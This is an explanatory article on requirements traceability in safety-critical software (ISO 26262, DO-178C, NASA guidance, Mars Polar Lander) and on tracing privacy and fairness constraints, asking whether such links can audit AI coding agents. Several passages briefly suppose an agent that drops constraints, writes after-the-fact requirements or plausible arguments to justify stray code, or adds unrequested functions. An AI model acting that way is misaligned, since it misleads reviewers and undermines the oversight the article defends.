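# Can traceability from safety goals to code audit AI coding agents?

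## What does certified safety-critical software mean by traceability?

In software engineering, traceability is the ability to follow a requirement forward to its design, code and tests, and to follow any of these back to the requirement. Engineers record it as trace links, each of which is a claim that one item, such as a function in the source code, serves another, such as a requirement. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices keep these links because their certification standards require them, and an assessor can ask to see them. The practice is much older than generative AI and suits large teams that work for years on one product, where the person who wrote a safety requirement rarely writes the code that implements it.

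AI coding agents raise the same problem. They are language models that plan, write, run and revise software over many steps with little human input. A person may supply a page of instructions and get back several thousand lines of code with passing tests, after the agent has made many design decisions that no human saw. If the instructions included a condition such as "the car must never do this", the finished code may meet it, may meet it only in some operating modes, or may not meet it because the agent dropped it along the way. Passing tests are weak evidence that the code meets the condition if the same agent wrote them from the same reading of the instructions. An auditor needs to be able to trace the original condition to the lines that implement it, and every line back to the reason it exists, as the certified industries can, at least in principle.

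### The running example: a torque controller

In a connected electric car, the torque controller is the software that reads the pedals and the cruise control and sets how hard the motor turns. A safety goal is a top-level statement of a hazard the system must prevent, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis. The torque controller's safety goal is that the car never accelerates without driver demand. The car's software must also respect a value constraint, which is a top-level demand that protects something other than physical safety. In this example, the constraint protects privacy by requiring consent before location history leaves the car. A careless edit could violate either one, but the standards described below deal with the safety goal.

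The example is invented, but the device is ordinary. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System With Electronic Throttle* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) analyses a generic version for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A sensor in the accelerator pedal sends a voltage to a powertrain control module. The module converts the voltage into a desired torque, reconciles that with requests from cruise control and the stability system, and sends a command to the electronics that power the motor. When the driver presses the accelerator and brake together, the module has to determine whether the driver means to stop, and it may consider the car's speed and how long both pedals have been down. If so, it overrides the accelerator.

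The running example reduces all this to the rule that the brake always overrides the accelerator. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*, a 2019 notice, withdrew a 2012 proposal to require a brake override in the United States. A manufacturer there that wants the rule in its code should therefore look for the justification in the hazard analysis.

### From hazard to code in a car

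ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Well before any software exists, engineers following it define the system's boundary, work out how each of its functions could go wrong, and list the resulting hazards for the whole vehicle. They rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and whether the driver could keep control. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL.

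Becker and colleagues examined 19 functions of the accelerator system and found 132 possible malfunctions, which they reduced to seven vehicle-level hazards with the help of a second method of analysis. They rated "potential uncontrolled vehicle propulsion" ASIL D. For two of the seven hazards, the analysts' ratings varied because objective data were lacking. The rating for uncontrolled propulsion also drops to ASIL B for a feature that works only at standstill, such as a hill-holder, because any collision would be at low speed.

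Developers refine the safety goal in steps, replacing each goal or requirement with more detailed ones meant to achieve it together. Functional safety requirements specify what the system must do to meet the goal, regardless of the technology. Technical safety requirements specify how, including the signals, the time limits and which tasks fall to hardware and which to software. Software safety requirements cover the software's tasks. Developers use these to design the individual units, write the code and run the tests.

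Becker and colleagues stopped at the functional level, before any software was specified in detail, and still had 202 requirements for one subsystem of one car. They derived 112 functional safety requirements from seven safety goals, and 49 of those requirements were for the powertrain control module. They added the other 90 safety requirements with the help of a US military standard, and noted that the later parts of ISO 26262, on system, hardware and software development, might have led to these as well.

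Here is one path through such a tree for the torque controller. The identifiers and time limits are made up, but the levels come from the standard.

| Level | Identifier | Content | Links up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | HZ-1 | The motor drives the car when the driver has not asked for it | Hazard analysis |
| Safety goal (ASIL D) | SG-1 | The car never accelerates without driver demand | HZ-1 |
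| Functional safety requirement | FSR-1 | The controller requests drive torque only on demand from the pedal or the cruise control, and the brake overrides both | SG-1 |
| Technical safety requirement | TSR-1 | The control unit reads the pedal, cruise and brake signals every 10 milliseconds and cuts drive torque within 50 milliseconds once a valid demand ends | FSR-1 |
| Software safety requirement | SSR-1 | The software withholds drive torque unless the pedal or the cruise control demands it and the brake is off | TSR-1 |
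| Unit design | UD-1 | One function takes three true-or-false inputs and returns one answer: torque permitted or not | SSR-1 |
| Code | `torque_permitted` | (pedal pressed or cruise active) and not brake pressed | UD-1 |
| Tests | T-1 to T-4 | Pedal alone: permitted. Cruise alone: permitted. Neither: refused. Pedal and brake together: refused | SSR-1 |

The tests link to the requirement, not the code. A tester who worked from the code would only confirm that the function behaves as written. T-4 exists because SSR-1 mentions the brake, and it would fail if a developer left the brake condition out of the decision.

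A real project has hundreds of such paths, and they overlap. FSR-1 would have several technical requirements under it, such as one for a broken pedal sensor, and a single function may serve several requirements.

### Why the links run both ways

The links usually take the form of a matrix, with requirements on one side and design elements, code and tests on the other. Tracing forward from a requirement exposes omissions. If SSR-1 has no function linked to it, nobody has written the code, and if it has a function but no test, nobody has checked it. Tracing backward from the code exposes functions that trace to no requirement. These matter in a safety-critical product because every extra function is one more thing that can turn the motor.

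NASA's *SWE-052*, the software engineering handbook page on two-way traceability, lists six links. The software's class determines which of them a project must maintain. Classes run from A, for crewed spaceflight, down to F, for general office and business computing.

| Link between | Classes | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements and software requirements | A, B, C, F | A system demand that the software ignores, or a software requirement with no source |
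| Software requirements and system hazards | A, B, C, D | A hazard that no software requirement controls |
| Software requirements and design components | A, B, C | A requirement that the design has dropped |
| Design components and code | A, B, C | Missing functions, or code outside the design |
| Software requirements and verifications | A, B, C, D, F | An untested requirement, or a test with no purpose |
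| Software requirements and non-conformances | A, B, C, D, F | A known defect whose consequences nobody can look up |

The hazard link is the most important one for auditing a safety goal. It ties a software requirement directly to the hazard reports, so a reader can learn that SSR-1 is about runaway acceleration without tracing every level in between. According to NASA, the typical safety analysis begins by sorting functions into those that must work and those that must not work. Torque without demand must not work. The link to non-conformances, or recorded defects, is similarly useful after a failure, so when T-4 fails, the team can immediately see which goal is at risk.

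Links also show what a change will affect. If the manufacturer decides that cruise control may hold the car in stop-and-go traffic, an engineer can follow the links from FSR-1 down to the units and tests that need to be reviewed again.

NASA calls an element with no source an "orphan". Under its guidance, the project team and the assurance staff discuss whether they need the orphan rather than deleting it automatically. If they need it, they add the missing requirement. This is sensible among people who know each other's work, but it also lets anyone justify an orphan by writing a requirement for it afterwards, and an AI coding agent can produce a plausible one in seconds. The discussion is therefore a far more important check than the finished matrix.

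### From system requirement to code in an aircraft

The aviation counterpart is DO-178C, completed in 2011, the latest in a series that began in 1982. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises it in the circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), under which applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce the records that demonstrate it.

DO-178C starts further down the chain than ISO 26262, after engineers have analysed the aircraft and its systems and allocated some system requirements to software. Developers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them directly. The chain continues with the source code, the executable program compiled from it, and tests against both levels of requirements. In aviation terms, SSR-1 would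 be a high-level requirement and UD-1, spelled out input by input, a low-level one.

Developers have sometimes considered two levels of software requirements unnecessary and merged them into a single document. Certification authorities objected because some of these mergers lost the links between the levels, and nobody identified the requirements that had no parent. The safety argument also depends on the links from system requirements to high-level requirements. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which set out to write down the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit, notes that if the high-level requirements are a poor refinement of the system requirements, software can satisfy them perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function. If someone had left the brake out of SSR-1, the code could match SSR-1 exactly and pass every test, and the car would still drive on against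 the brake.

### Derived requirements

A derived requirement is one that engineers add during design and that does not come directly from a higher requirement. Engineers must send it back to the safety assessment. Such requirements are normal. Maheve (2025), on requirements management in aerospace, describes derived functional and safety requirements that originate at several phases of development, including architecture review and safety analysis.

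For example, Becker and colleagues describe how some manufacturers use software to make electric cars creep forward when the driver releases the brake, as a combustion-engine car with an automatic gearbox does. With the accelerator released, the control module feeds the motor enough current for a preset idle torque. Suppose a designer adds this to the torque controller as DR-1, "with Drive selected and both pedals released, apply a small preset torque". Nothing in the table above requires it. It improves the feel of the car in a car park, but it also makes the car accelerate with no foot on the pedal and no cruise control active, which is close to what SG-1 forbids.

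The designer should not decide alone whether selecting Drive counts as driver demand, or how much torque is harmless. Those answers depend on the hazard analysis, which considers where the car might be standing, who might be in front of it, and how fast the driver could react. So DR-1 goes back to the safety assessors, who may accept it with a cap on speed, change the wording of the goal, or refuse it.

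In aviation, developers of any software to which DO-178C sets objectives must give their derived requirements to a separate system-level safety process. DO-178C contains no safety analysis of its own and relies on that process. Holloway and Graydon treat this hand-over as part of the reason an argument that software is correct can count as an argument that it is safe. Without it, the safety assessment would not cover behaviour added after the assessors reviewed the design.

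The ordinary tests, T-1 to T-4, would all still pass if a separate function added the creep torque to the motor command after `torque_permitted` had returned. Only the backward trace would reveal that function, because its parent would be a derived requirement or, if the designer wrote nothing down, it would have no parent. An agent told to make the car behave normally at parking speed could easily write such a function.

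### How the demands grow with criticality

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists 71 objectives for Level A (where failure could be catastrophic), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet, but the developer still has to justify the classification.

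The main change in traceability requirements is between Level D and Level C. At Level D, the developer must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, that they comply with and trace to the system requirements, and that the finished program meets them. Holloway and Graydon's level-by-level reconstruction shows that low-level requirements enter only at Level C, along with the links down to the source code. A Level D program can therefore meet its high-level requirements without a recorded reason for any particular line. NASA's list has the same division, with links from requirements to design and from design to code required only for Classes A, B and C.

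The additions at Levels B and A mostly concern how far to trust the evidence. The requirement for structural coverage, a measure of which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercised, becomes stricter at each step from Level C to Level A. Level B also adds many checks that need independence, meaning that the person who verifies an item is not the person who wrote it. These include checking that high-level requirements comply with system requirements, low-level requirements with high-level requirements, and source code with low-level requirements, so a second person reviews each link from system requirements to code. The drafters evidently had two people in mind. DO-178C was finished in 2011 and could hardly have settled whether two runs of the same language model would count as independent.

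For cars, the ASIL similarly scales effort to risk. SG-1 is rated ASIL D, the strictest level, and everything below it in the table inherits that level unless the engineers can justify dividing responsibility for the goal between independent parts.

### One real chain

Manufacturers seldom publish their traceability records, but *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) includes such records for a research system that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft. The team aimed for Level B and started from 19 system requirements inspired by a NASA project. Their review of the high-level requirements covered 16 items, and there were 32 low-level requirements. A commercial tool stored the links between all three levels and from there to the functions in the code. For example, the high-level requirement to detect traffic within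 the surveillance volume is linked to two system requirements above it and nine low-level requirements below it.

After drafting the high-level requirements and linking each to its parent, the team modelled the set in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found that the system could identify a collision threat and then start no avoidance manoeuvre, a gap the links had not revealed. The requirement on choosing a manoeuvre did not specify when to begin, and the requirement on commanding it did not specify which threat came first. The team tightened both, added two derived requirements with a written rationale, and ran the check again without finding a counterexample.

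A code generator produced most of the program from a graphical model, and engineers wrote the parts that join the subsystems. All 44 test cases in the final sequence passed. An earlier run had covered only 62 per cent of statements and 39 per cent of decisions in the file that determines the avoidance manoeuvre. Zrelli and colleagues point to support functions that the generator had added and the tests never reached. The purpose of machine-written code can evidently be hard to find in the requirements even when no language model wrote it.

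The project did not complete its integration phase, yet the tool's summary for the coding phase marks as 100 per cent fulfilled the objective that the output of software integration is complete and correct, along with two objectives on the parameter data file. The same report lists full system-level verification, including the generation of parameter data, among the remaining work.

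## What does a complete chain of links prove about the goal?

A complete chain of links proves only that somebody has connected every item to another one. The drone project's links did not reveal that its avoidance manoeuvre might never start. Similarly, the link from SSR-1 to FSR-1 in the torque controller records only an engineer's opinion that the software requirement serves the functional one. Whether the car will behave as FSR-1 requires once the software meets SSR-1 depends on facts about pedals, sensors and motors that a traceability matrix does not record.

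### The entailment condition

Two computer scientists, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gave the missing condition a precise form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises. A requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true. Domain knowledge, K, describes the world as it is without the software or in spite of it. A specification, S, is a property that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy R. Requirements engineers have finished their work when

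K, S ⊢ R

which means that K and S together entail R: anyone who accepts every statement in K and S can derive R by logic alone. K and S must also be consistent with each other. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) calls this the widely accepted definition of the problem that requirements engineering has to solve.

K is needed because software only reads inputs and writes outputs, while a safety goal is about a car on a street. For the torque controller, the statements might be as follows.

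- S: the software permits drive torque only if the pedal signal or the cruise signal is on and the brake signal is off.
- K1: the pedal signal is on only while the driver presses the accelerator.
- K2: the cruise signal is on only while the driver has cruise control engaged.
- K3: the brake signal is on whenever the driver presses the brake.
- K4: the motor drives the car only while the software permits torque.
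- R: the motor drives the car only while the driver demands it, by pedal or cruise control, and is not braking.

To derive R, suppose the motor is driving the car. K4 implies that the software has permitted torque. S then requires the pedal or cruise signal to be on and the brake signal to be off. K1 and K2 imply that the driver is pressing the accelerator or has cruise control engaged. K3 implies that the driver is not braking, since the brake signal would otherwise be on. These conclusions establish R, and the derivation uses every premise.

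The chain does not quite establish the safety goal. SG-1 forbids the car to accelerate without driver demand, but a car with no motor torque will still accelerate down a hill. Either the goal should be about the motor, as hazard HZ-1 is, or the controller needs a further requirement to hold the car on a slope. The link between SG-1 and FSR-1 looks equally sound in both cases.

### A full matrix and a failed goal

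Suppose that nobody wrote down K3. The brake signal comes from a switch behind the brake pedal, and after some years the switch sticks in the "off" position. The driver has cruise control engaged, sees stopped traffic and brakes. The function receives pedal off, cruise on and brake off, so it permits torque, and the motor pulls against the brakes.

| Item | Linked to | Met while the switch is stuck? |
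|---|---|---|
| SG-1, no acceleration without driver demand | HZ-1 | No |
| FSR-1, the brake overrides pedal and cruise control | SG-1 | No |
| TSR-1, read the signals and cut torque when a valid demand ends | FSR-1 | Yes, judged by the signals |
| SSR-1, withhold torque unless there is a demand and the brake is off | TSR-1 | Yes, if "brake" means the signal |
| UD-1, three inputs and one answer | SSR-1 | Yes |
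| `torque_permitted` | UD-1 | Yes |
| T-1 to T-4 | SSR-1 | All pass |

The matrix has no missing links. The failure lies between FSR-1, where "brake" means the pedal under the driver's foot, and TSR-1, where it means a signal on a wire. T-4 cannot reveal this because the tester sets the brake input to "pressed" by hand, bypassing the switch. Even a machine-checked proof that the code meets SSR-1 would leave the mismatch in place, since it occurs above SSR-1 in the chain.

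An engineer who had written K3 down would probably have doubted it, because switches stick. One remedy is to add a second sensor that measures brake-line pressure, and a software requirement to treat the brake as pressed if either sensor reports it. K3 then becomes the weaker, more believable assumption that the two sensors never miss the same press of the pedal. A competent failure analysis of the sensors would normally lead to the same remedy, but the matrix would have been complete whether or not anyone did that analysis.

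### When subgoals achieve their parent

Zave and Jackson's condition relates the specification directly to the requirement. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a requirements method, applies a similar test each time a goal is broken into subgoals. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, Axel van Lamsweerde defines when a set of subgoals G₁ to Gₙ correctly refines a parent goal G, given a set of statements about the domain, Dom. The symbol ⊨ again means "entails".

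| Condition | Formal statement | A failure in the torque controller |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G | Nobody states that the brake signal follows the brake pedal |
| Consistency | {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | SSR-1 forbids torque with both pedals released, and DR-1, the creep function, demands it |
| Minimality | Without any one Gᵢ, the rest and Dom do not entail G | An extra requirement forbids torque when the driver presses both pedals, which SSR-1 already covers |

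Completeness is meaningless without consistency, because in logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion. A set containing both SSR-1 and an unrestricted DR-1 would therefore "achieve" SG-1 and also its opposite. A matrix would not reveal the contradiction, because it would show only that both requirements are well linked.

The minimality test needs more care in safety work, because engineers add backups on purpose. If the domain statements assume that the brake switch always works, the pressure sensor is redundant and fails the test. If they assume only that at least one of the two works at any moment, both are needed to meet the goal. A requirement that fails the test may be useless, or the domain statements may assume too much about the hardware.

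In KAOS, refinement stops when each subgoal can be assigned to a single component, which may be a person, a device or a piece of software. A subgoal assigned to the software under development is a requirement. Van Lamsweerde calls a subgoal assigned to something in the software's surroundings an expectation, and the software cannot enforce it. K3 is an expectation on the brake switch. KAOS also has a standard pattern for goals that mention something the software cannot observe. The designer replaces the unobservable condition with an observable one, here the signal for the pedal, and must add a subgoal that the two always agree. An engineer who used this pattern between FSR-1 and TSR-1 would routinely have written K3.

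Software can also search for missing subgoals. A solver looks for a situation in which all the subgoals and domain statements are true but the parent goal is false. In Van Lamsweerde's example, the parent goal is that a train progresses to the next block of track. The first refinement has two subgoals, that the signal will eventually turn to "go" and that the train moves on when it does. The solver found a situation in which the train went back to the previous block before the signal changed, which pointed to a missing third subgoal, that the train waits where it is. The same search would find the stuck switch in the torque controller example if K3 were left out. Because the search covers only situations up to a chosen size, finding none does not prove that the refinement has no flaws.

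### Satisfaction arguments and assurance cases

A satisfaction argument is a stated reason why lower requirements, together with named assumptions, achieve a higher one. The derivation of R above is a small example. Van Lamsweerde describes supplying these arguments as an important and often neglected part of the requirements engineer's job. They need not be in formal logic. For FSR-1, two sentences would be enough: "The software withholds torque whenever the brake signal is on. This achieves the override if the signal is on whenever the driver brakes, which the brake switch supplier must show."

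Van Lamsweerde points out in *Requirements Engineering* that chaining arguments of this kind from the lowest requirements to the top goal produces the trace links as a by-product. Each link exists because some argument uses the item at its lower end. This gives a stricter test for orphans than the matrix does. Van Lamsweerde counts a requirement as pertinent only if the argument for at least one goal uses it. A requirement invented afterwards to give stray code a parent will satisfy the matrix, but usually no argument will use it.

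A valid argument can still rest on a false assumption. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde works through a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot read the driver's intention, so it releases the brake when the motor speeds up. The argument depends on two assumptions, that the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator and that the driver presses it exactly when he or she wants to start. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the motor also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when nobody is pressing the pedal. Van Lamsweerde finds this by negating each assumption and asking what could make the negation true. The same paper cites a serious incident in which an A320 landed in Warsaw on a rainy day. The incident may have come from an implicit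 assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, when in fact they may not turn on a film of water.

Satisfaction arguments fit into an assurance case, a larger structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety, and ISO 26262 requires one. The top claim might be SG-1. Engineers divide it into subclaims until each rests on evidence a reader can inspect, such as a test report or failure data for the brake switch. A satisfaction argument shows that the goal follows if the premises are true, and the assurance case adds the reasons to believe the premises.

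A reviewer of either document should first look for a case where the motor drives the car against the brake while every premise holds. If the reviewer can describe one, a premise is missing. The reviewer should then find out who is responsible for each assumption and how it could become false. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) explains that engineers make assumptions explicit so they can check them with the people who own the sensors and actuators. The reviewer also has to check whether each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. T-1 to T-4 are good evidence that `torque_permitted` computes the right answer from its inputs, but they are not evidence for K3.

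A well-written satisfaction argument can still persuade reviewers when it is wrong. An AI coding agent can produce a fluent argument as quickly as it can produce a requirement, and a tired reviewer may accept "the brake signal reflects the brake pedal" because it sounds obvious. The counterexample search and the supplier's failure data are more useful here than the prose because neither depends on how well the argument reads.

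*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) raises a different objection, that a single derivation at design time is inadequate for systems built on language models because their actions are partly random and the world around them changes. It proposes a loop in which the system acts, verifies the result and adds what it has verified to K, so that confidence in the requirement grows with each pass. That suits an agent carrying out tasks where a failed attempt does little harm. But the torque function, once the agent has written it, is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a single argument can cover it. Somebody has to make that argument again if an agent rewrites the function or a supplier changes the switch.

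### How small losses add up

The torque controller's chain takes five steps from the safety goal to the code. Suppose that a project starts with 200 constraints and that each step preserves a constraint with probability 0.98. The figure is only an illustration. The share that survives all five steps is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so about 181 of the 200 constraints reach the code and about 19 do not. Each step loses only about four, which a project team could easily regard as good work. To bring the expected loss down to one constraint in 200, every step would have to preserve 99.9 per cent.

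The multiplication assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is often false. A vaguely worded constraint may be mishandled at every step, while a precise one gets through them all. The total loss can range from four constraints, if all five steps mishandle the same four, to 20, if each step mishandles a different four. The estimate of 19 is close to the worst average that a 2 per cent error rate can produce, and a real project with that rate might lose far fewer.

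Losses may also come in clusters. If an agent leaves out a paragraph when condensing a long requirements document, every constraint in that paragraph is lost. Clustering doesn't change the average loss over many projects, but one project may lose no constraints and the next may lose forty.

Independence matters most for the checks. A reviewer who catches nine in ten losses would reduce the 19 to about two, but only if they compare the code with the original constraints. A reviewer who compares it with the software requirements will miss any constraint lost before those requirements were written, and so will tests derived from the requirements.

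### Mars Polar Lander

NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander in nearly this way. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the programme for NASA, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to software that shut down the descent engines too early. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had "little doubt" about this one.

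Each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive positive readings as contact. In most of the ground tests that JPL describes, the false signal lasted long enough to be treated as contact.

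The system requirements included a safeguard that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that the project later changed to 40 metres. This prohibition was the only part of the three touchdown requirements that did not reach the software requirements.

| System requirement | Corresponding software requirement |
|---|---|
| Sample the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry into the atmosphere | Check each of the three sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
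| Do not use the data until 12 (later 40) metres above the surface | None |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that has failed | When touchdown detection is enabled, mark a sensor as bad if it indicates touchdown on two consecutive reads |
| Base touchdown on two consecutive reads of a single sensor | Generate the landing event on two consecutive reads from any good sensor |

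The software therefore read the sensors from well before the legs unfolded, and when one gave two positive readings, it stored "touchdown" for that leg. At 40 metres it ran the health test. The jolt was long over, so the sensor read normally and passed, but nothing had cleared the stored value. The software was now allowed to act on that value, so it cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The team for the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the fault by adding one line that resets the stored value.

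A matrix with one row per numbered requirement would probably have missed the omission. The 40-metre prohibition was the last sentence of the first requirement, and the software document did contain a requirement derived from that one, on sampling. A matrix with a row for each "shall" would have exposed the omission, because the prohibition's row would have been empty. Trying to link the prohibition to a test would also have exposed it, because the unit tests covered only the written software requirements and the list for system testing left the prohibition out too. JPL concluded that testing whether the software ignored earlier sensor data could have caught the fault.

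Copying the sentence across might still not have been enough. The software did wait until 40 metres before it acted on a touchdown, and a designer could have read "use" in that sense and considered the rule met. That mistake would have been harder to make with a satisfaction argument. The engines must run until a leg is on the ground, and the software stops them after a healthy sensor gives two consecutive positive readings. To show that the software meets the goal, somebody has to assume that a healthy sensor gives such readings only on the ground. If the 40-metre rule is understood correctly, this assumption has to hold only in the last seconds of the descent, long after the legs have stopped moving. Without the rule, it also has to hold while the legs unfold, and a component test on 16 June 1997 had already given signs that it did not. The engineers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks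 later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there, and nobody considered the false signals.

After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their analysis listed a premature touchdown signal. According to JPL, the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts accepted this description and had no concerns. The fault was found only after the lander was lost, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down prematurely.

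## Can value constraints such as privacy and fairness be traced at all?

A value constraint such as privacy or fairness can have trace links only after somebody turns it into a statement that code can meet or violate. Engineers can measure whether a lander's engines ran until touchdown, but no instrument measures privacy or fairness, and people who agree that both matter often disagree about what a car's software must do to respect them. Writing the statement involves moral choices as well as technical ones, and an auditor needs to know who made them and why.

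### From a value to a design requirement

In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a structure for recording these choices. Delft Design for Values (2018) presents it as a systematic way for engineers to make values specific. The hierarchy has values such as privacy at the top, then norms, which are general rules about what people should do or achieve, and then design requirements that an engineer can build to.

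*Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), a blog summary of van de Poel's paper, describes two relations between the levels. Each element specifies the one above it, and also exists for the sake of the one above it. Van de Poel's example is housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm might be that hens have enough room to move, and a requirement under it might be a minimum area per hen. European Union law requires at least 750 square centimetres per hen in the cages it still allows. An inspector can measure that area, but the requirement exists only for the sake of the hens' welfare.

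Van de Poel's lecture slides, published by the Dutch information professionals' association KNVI, distinguish clarifying what a value means in general (conceptualisation) from making it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context (specification). Whether privacy protects passengers as well as drivers is a philosophical question, but it takes someone who knows the car to identify which of its signals reveal its location.

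Van de Poel also requires each norm to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together to be sufficient. The second criterion resembles the completeness condition for subgoals, but no solver can check it, so people have to judge whether the norms are enough.

### Consent for location history

Here is one way to refine the running example's constraint on location history, with invented identifiers.

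| Level | Content | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | |
| Conceptualisation | People control who learns where they have been | Other meanings of privacy, such as not being watched inside the car |
| Norm VN-1 | Location history leaves the car only with the driver's informed consent | Passengers, and history that stays in the car for the next owner to find |
| Design requirement VR-1 | Before the first export for each purpose, the car asks the driver on its screen and stores the answer | Whether the driver understood the question or felt free to refuse |
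| Design requirement VR-2 | The software sends location history only if it holds a current "yes" for that purpose | What the recipient does with the data |
| Code rule CR-1 | Every data export call goes through one function, `export_data`, which blocks location fields unless there is a matching "yes" | Data that reveal the location under another name |

Some of these omissions are defensible. For example, a manufacturer may decide that VN-1 covers only the driver, because a car cannot easily ask passengers it has no way to identify. Readers can see that decision in the table and dispute it.

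The loss at VR-1 is more serious. A driver collects a new car, wants directions home, and taps "Accept" on four screens without reading them. The car stores a "yes" for sharing location history with an insurer. From then on, VR-1, VR-2 and CR-1 all hold and every test passes, but the driver has not given informed consent. Nobody wrote down the premise that a stored "yes" means the driver understood and agreed, the same kind of omission as with the stuck brake switch. The software cannot enforce this premise, but the manufacturer can test it by asking a sample of drivers a week later what they agreed to.

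CR-1 is concrete enough for ordinary tests. They can check that `export_data` blocks an export when there is no answer on file, when the driver has withdrawn consent, and when the driver agreed to a different purpose, and that it allows the export when purpose and answer match. But these tests all call `export_data`, so they cannot find a module that opens its own internet connection. Because CR-1 includes the word "every", checking it also requires searching the whole program for outgoing connections.

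The search will not catch location data under another name. A list of charging stations with dates and times is a good record of where the car has been, even if no field is labelled "location". A crash report may contain the last hundred positions because a programmer found them useful for debugging. It is safer for `export_data` to block every field that a named person has not reviewed.

### Soft goals

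Requirements engineers have long had the same difficulty with qualities such as security and ease of use, which they call non-functional requirements because they describe how well a system works rather than what it does. In *Using Non-Functional Requirements to Systematically Support Change*, Chung, Nixon and Yu (1995) treat these requirements as goals. Developers break the goals down while analysing the trade-offs and recording the reasons for each design decision. Such goals are called soft goals because they have no clear-cut criterion for success.

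The links in a graph of soft goals are weaker than entailment. A design choice helps or hurts a goal, and a goal with enough help counts as adequately met. Asking for consent separately for each purpose helps privacy but hurts ease of use, and a question that appears while the car is moving could hurt safety. A traceability matrix has no place to record that a choice hurts a goal, yet an auditor would learn a great deal from such entries because they show what the project gave up.

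Safety goals can also start out vague, as "driver demand" in SG-1 did, but a hazard analysis helps safety assessors settle the meaning. Honesty has no comparable analysis, but privacy has a rough counterpart in the data protection impact assessment, which European law requires when using personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people.

Value constraints are also hard to trace because each can require many links. *Dynamically Tracing Non-Functional Requirements through Design Pattern Invariants* (Cleland-Huang and Schmelzer) attributes the difficulty of tracing non-functional requirements to their complex interactions and their effects across the whole system. The consent constraint alone applies to navigation, charging, crash reports and the phone app. The links also go out of date. *Goal-Centric Traceability* (Cleland-Huang, Marrero and Berenbach, 2008) points out that later versions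 of a system are not guaranteed to keep such qualities, even when developers build them carefully into the first version.

Cleland-Huang proposes goal-centric traceability for such constraints. Developers draw a graph of the soft goals and their effects on each other. When someone proposes a change to what the software does, a probabilistic model estimates which parts of the graph are related to the affected code. The developers then judge how much the change would harm each goal and decide whether to go ahead. If an AI coding agent proposed adding charging records to the nightly diagnostic upload, this method should bring up the privacy goal even if nobody had linked diagnostics to privacy. The suggested links may be wrong, but the team only has to check a few for each change instead of maintaining a link from every component.

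Cleland-Huang and Schmelzer use design patterns, which are standard solutions to recurring design problems, and their invariants, the properties that must stay true wherever a developer uses the pattern. The export function could work the same way, with the invariant that no other code opens an outgoing connection. As long as that holds, a reviewer can check a constraint on the whole system locally, by reading one function to see whether the car checks for consent.

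### Which values leave a mark in code?

Consent checks, deletion deadlines and anonymised exports trace about as well as SSR-1 does. Each corresponds to particular lines of code, and a test can inspect the output. If the rule is that exported trips carry no vehicle number and no coordinates finer than one kilometre, a violation is easy to detect. But trips that follow the rule may still not be anonymous, since a car that spends every night in one village and every working day at one remote factory is easy to identify. The rule can be traced soundly to the code, but it may not be an adequate refinement of the privacy goal.

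Fairness across groups is different because usually no single line of code makes a system fair or unfair. For example, the errors of a camera that watches a driver's eyes and sounds an alarm at signs of drowsiness depend on its training data and on who is driving. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, report the view that an application's ethical value comes from its designed properties and its use together. A fairness requirement should therefore link to a measurement on the running system, recorded with the threshold, groups, date and software version. The team has to repeat the measurement whenever the camera's model or the population of drivers changes.

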